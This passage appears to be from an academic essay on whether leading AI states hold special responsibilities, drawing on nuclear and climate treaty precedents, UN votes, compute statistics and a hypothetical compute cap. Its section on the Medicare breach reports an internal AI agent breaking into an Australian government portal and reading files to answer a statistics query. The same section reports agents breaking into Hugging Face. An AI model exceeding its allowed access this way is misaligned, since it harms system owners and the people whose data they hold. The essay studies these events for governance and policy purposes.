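In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. The United States had argued that common but differentiated responsibilities were neither customary law nor a general principle of law, and had no bearing on treaties that did not mention them. The Court agreed that the principle creates no new obligations, but held that it guides the interpretation of treaties and customary law on the environment, even where a text does not mention it.

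The judges also drew on both reasons in Principle 7, writing that states should share the burden fairly in light of their historical and current emissions and their present capabilities. They placed states on a spectrum from the most developed to the least developed. In between are countries that have grown considerably since 1992 and now emit a great deal, though the Court named none. This view resembles the American argument against two fixed categories, but the Court also acknowledged the "historical responsibility of certain States", which the United States had long refused to do.

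The Court also ruled that the Annex I obligations are legally binding and that Kyoto remains in force, so a country that missed its target may have acted unlawfully. It held that the climate treaties do not replace the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, so a state that leaves the treaties still has that duty. A country is not entirely free to choose a weak target under the Paris Agreement either, since the Court required its pledge to reflect the highest ambition it can manage.

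The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes in its commentary *A landmark climate verdict* that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) write in *ICJ* that those harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations. A claimant would still have to find a court with jurisdiction, as the Marshall Islands discovered, and show that a particular state's breach caused the damage. Even so, the opinion makes Leclerc's verdict look too harsh, because judges can use the principle to decide how much a particular state should have done.

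### The five questions applied to both

| Question | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| What is the duty? | The five must not spread nuclear weapons and must negotiate disarmament; the others must not acquire them | All must act on emissions; developed countries should lead and must help others to pay |
| Who granted it? | Nearly all states, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | Nearly all states, but the United States denied that Principle 7 created obligations |
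| What rights come with it? | The five keep their weapons until disarmament; all may use nuclear energy | Developed countries receive no special rights |
| To whom does the holder answer? | To review conferences that need consensus; no inspectors check disarmament | To yearly conferences and expert reviewers, who cannot impose penalties under the Paris Agreement |
| How can it change? | By an amendment that all five must approve | Annex I grows only if a country agrees to join it; Paris pledges change every five years |

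### What kept states in and what drove them away

Both arrangements depended on states' consent, and vague wording made that consent easier to obtain than to maintain. Non-nuclear states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty expecting Article VI to lead to disarmament, while the five nuclear-weapon states expected it to lead to talks. Rich countries accepted the lead on climate change without agreeing on why they should take it. In both cases, the disagreement resurfaced when one side asked for something specific.

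The nuclear treaty has kept its members better than the climate treaties have, probably because it gives the states it restricts more in return. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. A country that leaves the nuclear treaty loses access to nuclear trade and alarms its neighbours, whereas a rich country that leaves the climate treaties saves money and still benefits from other countries' cuts. This fits the earlier argument that states are slow to accept an environmental responsibility that brings no special rights.

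States that forgo nuclear weapons are getting less in return, however. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in exchange Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Other governments could conclude that a country is safer if it keeps its nuclear weapons.

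Both dividing lines have also aged. The 1967 date mainly angers countries it excludes, while the 1992 list angers countries that are on it and see richer ones left off. Biniaz's preference for a movable line is persuasive for climate, where the line assigns a burden, but it would be dangerous for nuclear weapons because that line grants a privilege. If governments had moved the date to 1999, India and Pakistan would have gained a higher legal status by testing bombs, and other countries would have had a reason to copy them. A movable line has a drawback for climate too, since a country near the threshold may try to stay below it, but it doesn't give countries a reason to build weapons.

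States with complaints have had to pursue them outside the treaties. The nuclear and climate treaty conferences both work by consensus, so a state can usually block a text that criticises it. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, but Canada avoided this penalty by withdrawing. Weaker states obtained both advisory opinions by going to the General Assembly, where the nuclear powers and the largest emitters have one vote each. The Assembly requested the nuclear opinion by 78 votes to 43. It requested the climate opinion without a vote, on the initiative of Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people.

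## What leading AI states claim and what other states accept

Chinese officials tend to describe their country's place in AI as a responsibility, while American officials describe theirs as a lead. Other states have responded to both claims since 2024 through votes, declarations and requests.

### China's major-country responsibility

At a forum in Beijing in 2019, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said that China and the United States had significant responsibilities for governing AI because they led its development. She repeats the claim in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* and adds that the two countries' choices will shape humanity's future. Fu no longer holds office, but state media use similar language. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), published by the Communist Party's newspaper, describes cooperation between the two countries as "the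 responsibility of major countries to ensure that AI benefits all mankind". A September commentary in the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao Daily, *中美須共同承擔AI治理責任 引領全球應對技術挑戰* (2026), also called on both governments to share this responsibility and set an example.

China also promotes the Global Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2025. Fu lists its five principles as sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, people-centredness and a focus on action. For AI, she takes this to mean that countries should respect each other's development paths and write the rules together.

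Special responsibilities are compatible with sovereign equality if "responsibility" means only that major countries do more. Rich countries accepted heavier duties in the climate treaties without gaining any legal rank over poor ones, and China could similarly train foreign engineers or restrain its own laboratories while remaining the legal equal of every other state. The two ideas conflict if the two leading states settle the important questions first and then ask everyone else to agree, much as Castlereagh treated the smaller states at Vienna. Fu does not explain what should happen if Washington and Beijing agree on a rule that most other countries reject.

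China's position at the UN further complicates its claim. China often acts there with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that issues statements on behalf of "the Group of 77 and China". It can therefore speak as a major power in its dealings with the United States and still side with the countries seeking help at the UN. Gaskarth noticed something similar in climate diplomacy, where China preferred the forum that gave it lighter duties.

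Much of the Chinese criticism concerns what the United States should stop doing. Fu objects to American restrictions on technology, and People's Daily Online argues that such barriers violate developing countries' right to advance in science. Fu also points to China's domestic rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and labels for AI-made content, and to a safety framework that the government updated in September 2025. She writes that these measures aim to prevent abuse involving nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology. They may well restrain Chinese companies, but foreign governments have no agreed way to check. China has assigned itself a broad duty but has not said who would hold it accountable for neglecting it.

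### American leadership

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 that made it national policy to sustain and strengthen the country's global dominance in AI. The White House's action plan that July, subtitled *Winning the Race*, proposed exporting American AI systems to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

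The United States applied this policy in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and a related forum for governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the American position that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

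The panel's forty experts review existing research and publish a report each year, but they cannot dictate anything. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, because scientific reports on the climate helped bring about treaties that the United States came to dislike. Still, any small state could also argue that nobody may bind a sovereign without its consent. That principle protects the United States from other countries' rules but gives it no right to make rules for them.

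Trump mostly uses "leadership" to mean being ahead. He has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and in September 2026 he wrote that the United States was leading "China, and all others", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. Leadership in this sense doesn't involve even a voluntary duty to anyone else. In 1992, by contrast, the United States accepted a "special leadership role" on the environment for developed countries, although it denied that this created obligations.

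A supporter of this policy could reply that other democracies are safer if the most capable systems come from the United States rather than China. Some of those democracies may agree, but the benefit to them is incidental, and they cannot demand it as a duty. The administration has also left much of the restraint at home to companies. In September, Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

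### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. By September the United States was accusing China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China was accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly. After Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, China's foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese scholar's warning that governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that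 a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangered both countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports this agreement and the White House's announcement that both leaders would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, describes a weaker result, in which the two sides would continue their dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, but the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

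On either account, the channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It requires nothing of third states, but it also offers them little, because a message from Washington to Beijing doesn't warn anyone else.

The third meeting took place in November, during a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi wanted the two countries to tackle security risks together. The two sides also gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, both countries would keep AI "always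 under human control".

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the most specific claim a day later. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the two presidents wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

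An earlier promise was better documented. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it is still involved in the decision.

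The meetings show that each government treats the other as its main counterpart on AI, which is a limited form of recognition between peers. This falls well short of a great-power concert, because the United States mainly wants to stay ahead and China wants Washington to stop trying to hold others back.

### What the General Assembly has voted for

The United States and China both supported the General Assembly's first resolutions on AI but split over later decisions. In March 2024, the United States sponsored a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among the more than 120 co-sponsors. That July, China sponsored one on building AI capacity in developing countries, with the United States among the more than 140 co-sponsors.

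| Date | Subject | Who proposed it | Result | What it means for the leading AI states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI | United States | Adopted without a vote | The same safety expectations as for others, and encouragement to help poorer countries |
| July 2024 | AI capacity in developing countries | China | Adopted without a vote | Encouragement to share knowledge, training and technology |
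| August 2025 | A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Costa Rica and Spain led the talks | Adopted without a vote | An invitation to join discussions, with no special duty |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | Secretary-general | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | No new duty |
| November 2026, in committee | The UN's role in AI governance | Russia | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions | Pressure to widen access to AI |

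The February vote on the panel is the clearest test of whether other states accept the American position. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside Russia and China. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Ukraine abstained because of a Russian nominee's links to state institutions, but said it supported the panel. Spain's representative argued that AI needs frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

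Allies that rely on American technology and protection were thus willing to reject the American view of the UN's role. However, supporting the panel committed them to little, because it can only issue reports. Their votes would be stronger evidence of that willingness if the panel could inspect laboratories. Of the 193 UN members, 72 did not vote.

Russia's draft, which Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored, had much less support. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI. The United States and the European Union objected. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reports that Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, told reporters that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries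 and corporations. The Russian news site Vesti reports that the sponsors did not want AI to become a monopoly of chosen states or companies.

Russia has a permanent seat on the Security Council and is far behind the two leaders in AI, so it has an obvious interest in denying them a special status. Some opponents may also have disliked the sponsor more than the text. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how much authority states would give the UN, but 79 governments supported a draft that its main advocate presented as resistance to domination by a few. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

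### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries have mostly asked for a voice and for help. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 when the Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. It stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency, and called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". Uruguay repeated the demand on the group's behalf six months later.

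The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion of AI before. That is more than half of the UN's members, which suggests that few states had helped write the earlier declarations.

India has pressed in particular for access to AI. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance must also mean access for everyone, especially in the Global South. About sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. At the next summit, which India hosted a year later, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*.

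Brazil has worked through the BRICS, a group that also includes Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025, when Brazil chaired the group, its leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. African governments have sought more AI capacity of their own. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund to pay for computing, data and skills on the continent.

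China has had some success in turning such demands into support for its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Their decision to join is better evidence of recognition than a polite speech. But they make up less than a sixth of the UN's members, and China presents the body as a means of cooperation, so a country that joins for training or computing power has not agreed to take instructions from China.

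### A framework within a year

During the UN General Assembly's main week of speeches in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That week, Guterres urged competitors in AI to cooperate and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports.

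He went further on 23 November, at a summit the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, when he asked member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that need it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that states should also agree on common minimum standards for the most advanced systems, and that accountability must extend to the companies that build them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

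Guterres can propose all this but not require it, and he leaves office at the end of December. His successor will have to persuade the United States, whose president rejected global regulation four days before the Bridgetown summit. China's language is closer to Guterres's, but China has not said whether it would let outsiders test its best models.

According to allAfrica (2026), the UN chief described the concentration of the capacity to weaponise AI in two countries and a few companies as "an extremely dangerous development". He did not treat the leading states as guardians of everyone else. He also thought that power was moving from states to companies, and that only the UN had the legitimacy to lead a reform of global governance. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that he wanted countries exposed to the technology to have a voice in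 decisions about it. On that view, a state exposed to the danger has a claim to be heard, even if it cannot build the technology.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

France and Britain are permanent members of the Security Council but do not lead in AI, and both have tried to set terms for the states that do. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security began on 9 November with six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

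The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the call, and so made promises that their own government had not. The promises are voluntary, and the companies might have to break them if American law required secrecy, but other governments can cite the signatures if a company hides a serious incident. Macron also wants to make acceptance of the call's principles a condition of market access. That would give the promises much more force, though a market as large as the European Union could impose such a condition far more easily than a small country could.

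Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so an agreement there would bring in more of the countries whose participation matters than the Paris Call has. But Trump would have to accept it, and most of the world's states would still have no seat of their own in the G20.

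### Restraint, help and authority

Guterres, France, Britain and the other signatories of the Paris Call make most of the requests for restraint. They want testing, disclosure and human control, requirements that would fall most heavily on the countries with the most capable laboratories. The two leading states have discussed a narrower form of restraint in their talks on military AI. Many countries also want limits on weapons that choose their own targets. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports broad support in the General Assembly, and Guterres wants a binding treaty.

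Developing countries more often ask for help. China's 2024 resolution, the proposed UN fund and Russia's draft all concern access or capacity. So does the Bridgetown summit's call to action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South. Summit participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors. Such help can give the provider influence, since a country that trains its officials on Chinese or American systems may find it hard to switch. However, accepting help does not give the recipient a duty to obey the provider.

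None of these texts grants the United States or China authority over other states, and neither government has openly asked for it. China's first principle would count against such a request, and the United States could hardly demand that others accept its rules while rejecting global rules for itself. It can still use its control of technology to put pressure on other states without their consent, as it does by restricting China's access to the most advanced chips.

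Recognition is therefore uneven. The United States and China each accept that they must deal with the other, but not that they share a duty. The other permanent members are less accommodating. Russia objects to a monopoly, while France and Britain want commitments from both countries. Weaker states readily acknowledge how powerful the two are, which is part of what Simpson meant by recognising superiority "as a political fact", but they have not taken the further step he describes of turning that fact into rights.

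Some states instead want rights against the leading AI states. In Bridgetown an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should pay if one of its systems hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and argued that being able to stop using a product had "to be a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and on its own could not easily force a large company to accept that condition. It would have a better chance if many buyers demanded the same terms, which they could do without permission from Washington or Beijing.

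## Which special responsibilities AI risk could ground

The leading AI states could have four special responsibilities: restraining their own developers, warning other states of incidents, helping other states with safety and access, and enforcing limits on third states. The case for each depends on how much power the leading states have over the risks from AI, which is a great deal, although much of that power belongs to companies.

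### Who controls the capability

Developers train AI models on specialised chips, and the calculating these chips do is usually called "compute". It is often measured in equivalents of the H100, a processor made by the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

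Most of this capacity is in the United States. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone there and about 10 per cent to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. China has only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

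Almost no country besides the United States and China trains frontier models, the most capable of their time. Poleg, who analysed Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train them.

The two countries have less control over finished models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with enough chips can then run and alter the model. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American models. Developers cannot recall published weights, so third states would still have whatever models they had already downloaded if new training were limited.

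Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The figure for China in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips sold to companies based there, which the Chinese state does not necessarily own.

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, expect such companies to cooperate and compete with states rather than replace them, and governments to rely on private systems for some of their own work. If they are right, a state's power over AI is mostly the power to regulate it, and the state's duty is mostly to do that well.

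A company can have its headquarters in one country and its chips in another. If an American company builds a data centre in the Gulf, the host government can inspect the building, while the US government can regulate the company. A Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice looked at which state had influence over the killers rather than which was strongest. By that reasoning, a duty to prevent a particular AI disaster could fall on a host country or on Taiwan as well as on the two leading AI powers.

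Still, AI meets some of the conditions that were missing when states failed to develop a great-power responsibility for the environment. The strongest states are also the ones that matter most to the problem, and neglecting it could threaten international order. It is less clear that these states can expect any right in return for taking responsibility. They might gain one under France's idea of making market access depend on safety principles, though companies would benefit first.

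### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. The agent was an internal test model and lacked the safety measures in the company's public products.

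Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and left at least one file of its own. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said in New York on 24 September that there was no evidence so far that anyone's details had been affected (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

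In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then searched its records of billions of earlier runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell anyone in Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

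The first warning may also have been wrong. According to Information Age, the email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the model took login credentials from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later named three more agencies whose sites its models had accessed, and did not tell the last of them until 24 September.

A duty of control would have fallen first on OpenAI, which could have kept an unguarded model off the open internet or monitored its runs live, and also on the United States, where the company is based. Under the law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct does not generally count as the state's own unless the state directs or adopts it. But the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

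The difficulty is the word "knowingly", because in the same judgment the Court refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory merely because it controls that territory. A government that never asks its AI companies about accidents may therefore know of none to warn anyone about, and may break no rule by staying silent.

A special responsibility for the leading AI states would have to include a duty to find out about serious incidents. The United States could, for example, require developers to report them to a government office within 72 hours, and have that office telephone the country concerned. If this rule had applied from the day OpenAI's security team had the breach on record, Australia could have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when the company had not yet documented the breach.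 Australia was also responsible for checking its messages, since a prompt warning is of little use if it sits unread.

The United States would have benefited from such a rule itself. AI agents had also hacked American government websites, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026).

Australia sought an account directly from OpenAI. Albanese telephoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained about the delay and manner of the notice. A parliamentary committee later questioned the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In *How we will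 do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

The committee got information and an apology, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so both parts of accountability are at least possible. But Australia is a rich country where OpenAI wants to do business. A poorer country might have waited longer for the email and would have had less chance of questioning an executive.

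Albanese responded by telling the General Assembly that the UN's mission "cannot be entrusted solely to the great powers" or subcontracted to the richest companies, according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). He did not ask the great powers for protection. He had already joined more than 20 leaders in calling for greater oversight of AI, according to The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026).

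### Restraint and warning

Every state must take some care to prevent people on its territory from harming other countries, so the duty to restrain AI developers begins as a general responsibility. Most states can meet it easily because they have no frontier laboratories. The United States and China would have to test models before release, monitor models that companies use internally, and be ready to stop a training run. The duty becomes special if other states expect this extra care from these two in particular and can ask how well they have provided it.

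Neither the United States nor China needs a right over anyone else to restrain its own AI development, but each may refuse for fear that the other will use the time to get ahead. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also under constraint. This makes restraint more plausible as a mutual promise than as two separate acts of goodwill. The fear of falling behind is a weaker excuse for doing nothing at all. Keeping an unguarded agent off the internet would cause a company some inconvenience, but it is hard to see how it would lose the United States its lead.

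Warning others about failures is less demanding, but it still has drawbacks. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that a report of a failure makes everyone else safer, while the organisation that makes it bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. A sensible rule would let the affected state repair its systems before the details became public.

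Governments accepted a similar duty after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days after the explosion of 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station were among the first abroad to notice the radiation. Five months later states adopted a convention requiring any party to notify other countries at once of a nuclear accident that might affect them. The same rule applies to every party, but it places the greatest burden on countries with reactors. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states went further and declared that they would also report accidents involving their weapons.

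An AI convention could follow this model. All parties would report incidents that cross borders, and the leading AI states would also promise to search for them. The hardest part would be defining an incident. Radiation can be measured, but an AI agent may read a few files on a foreign server without its owner or its victim noticing.

### Help with safety and access

A state can help others with AI safety by sharing tests, repairing software they depend on, and training their officials. It can help them get access to AI by providing chips, computing time or models. The leading AI states have the means to do both, and helping with safety also serves their own interest. Zhang and Du want the two countries to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries and shared software, which is easier if the third countries can recognise an attack.

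The two kinds of help can conflict. A model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's software for engineers to fix could also find them for a thief. The provider must therefore decide whom to trust with access, which gives it some power over the recipient.

Governments already worry about this dependence. Srivastava and Bullock cite a French commission on AI which warned that weak control of the technology implies "a one-way dependence on other countries". They also mention India's determination to have its own "sovereign AI", a goal that Nvidia encourages and sells the chips for. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI offered Australian governments and businesses credits from its $1 billion cyber-defence fund. The credits may well be useful, but they could also make the victim more dependent on the company whose agent broke in.

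Recipients would be safer if they could choose between suppliers, keep what they had received and rely on terms that the provider could not suddenly change. Without such terms, a state or company that helps others can stop whenever they displease it, and nobody can hold it to a duty.

### A demand to obey a compute cap

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A third state that has not signed the agreement plans a training run three times that size, and the two powers order it to stop.

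The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed each achieves and by how long they run. If an H100 achieves 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 of them would reach the cap in about 29 days and finish the planned run in about 87. That is less than 0.6 per cent of the world total that Stanford HAI reports, so a medium-sized country could have that many. Even 25,000 chips could finish the run in almost a year, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as count them.

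The five questions produce poor answers for the two powers:

1. What is the duty? They say it is to protect everyone from dangerous AI. The order itself, though, places a duty on the third state. If they have already trained models above the cap and keep using them, it also protects their lead.
2. Who granted it? They granted it to each other. Their agreement cannot bind a state that has not accepted it.
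3. What rights come with it? They claim a right to set the limit and to punish those who exceed it, and presumably a right to inspect.
4. To whom do they answer? Each can complain if the other cheats. The third state can complain too, but neither has promised to listen.
5. How can it change? The two can raise or lower the cap whenever they agree.

The fifth answer matters more than it may seem, because developers keep finding ways to get similar performance from smaller models. Stanford HAI notes that the small open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A cap meant to stop dangerous models would have to fall as methods improved, so the third state would not know how much it was giving up.

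In relation to the third state, then, the order is a privilege that the two powers claim. Their promise to each other may still restrain them, and the third state's refusal would not release them from it.

If the third state signs, it takes on a legal obligation of its own. A signature obtained by threatening an attack would be void under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but the convention has no equally clear rule against economic pressure. If the two powers had threatened to cut off the country's chips, its signature would probably still bind it, but would be weak evidence of what it thought of the cap.

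If the third state also got something in return, such as a fixed amount of computing time each month on machines in the leading states, it would have a reason to stay. It would matter which side acted first, since non-nuclear states gave up the bomb at once and are still waiting for disarmament. One remedy would be to suspend the third state's obligation automatically in any month when it did not receive the computing time.

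A vote on changes to the cap would give a state other than the two AI leaders some control over the future. If every state had one vote, the leading AI states would not accept the result, and if votes depended on compute, the other states' votes would not count. The method states adopted in 1920 for electing international judges suggests a compromise. A change to the cap could require the agreement of both leading AI states and, in a separate vote, a majority of the others.

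Finally, suppose a small state can appeal a penalty. Disputes would be common, because engineers may disagree about whether two connected runs count as one, or whether later adjustments to a finished model count towards its total. An independent panel could examine the records and lift the penalty if the accusation was mistaken. A small state might value this more than a vote, since one vote among many rarely decides anything and an appeal lets it defend itself against a much stronger state's accusation.

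With all four changes, enforcing the cap would be a recognised special responsibility among the states that had joined. It would not give the two powers authority over a fourth state that had stayed out.

The table puts the same questions to all four roles as things stood in early December 2026.

| Question | Restraint | Warning | Help | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the duty? | To monitor developers at home and stop dangerous work | To find out about incidents and tell the states affected | To share safety tools, training and access | To keep third states within limits |
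| Who granted it? | General law requires basic care; many states ask for more | No treaty requires it; some states and companies have promised it | General Assembly resolutions encourage it | Nobody |
| What rights come with it? | None over other states | Perhaps a short period of secrecy while the victim makes repairs | None, though dependence gives influence | Inspection and punishment |
| To whom does the holder answer? | Voters and courts at home; foreign critics | The affected state, if it learns of the incident | Recipients, who have little leverage | At most, the other enforcing state |
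| How can it change? | Through national law | Through a convention or settled practice | Mostly as the provider decides | As the enforcing states agree |

### Plans that give the great powers a role

Several writers have proposed that great powers limit AI, but they would give third states very different positions.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to restrain one another by threat. They argue that if one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert action and cyberattacks and, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to track advanced chips and guard model weights so that terrorists and rogue states cannot obtain either.

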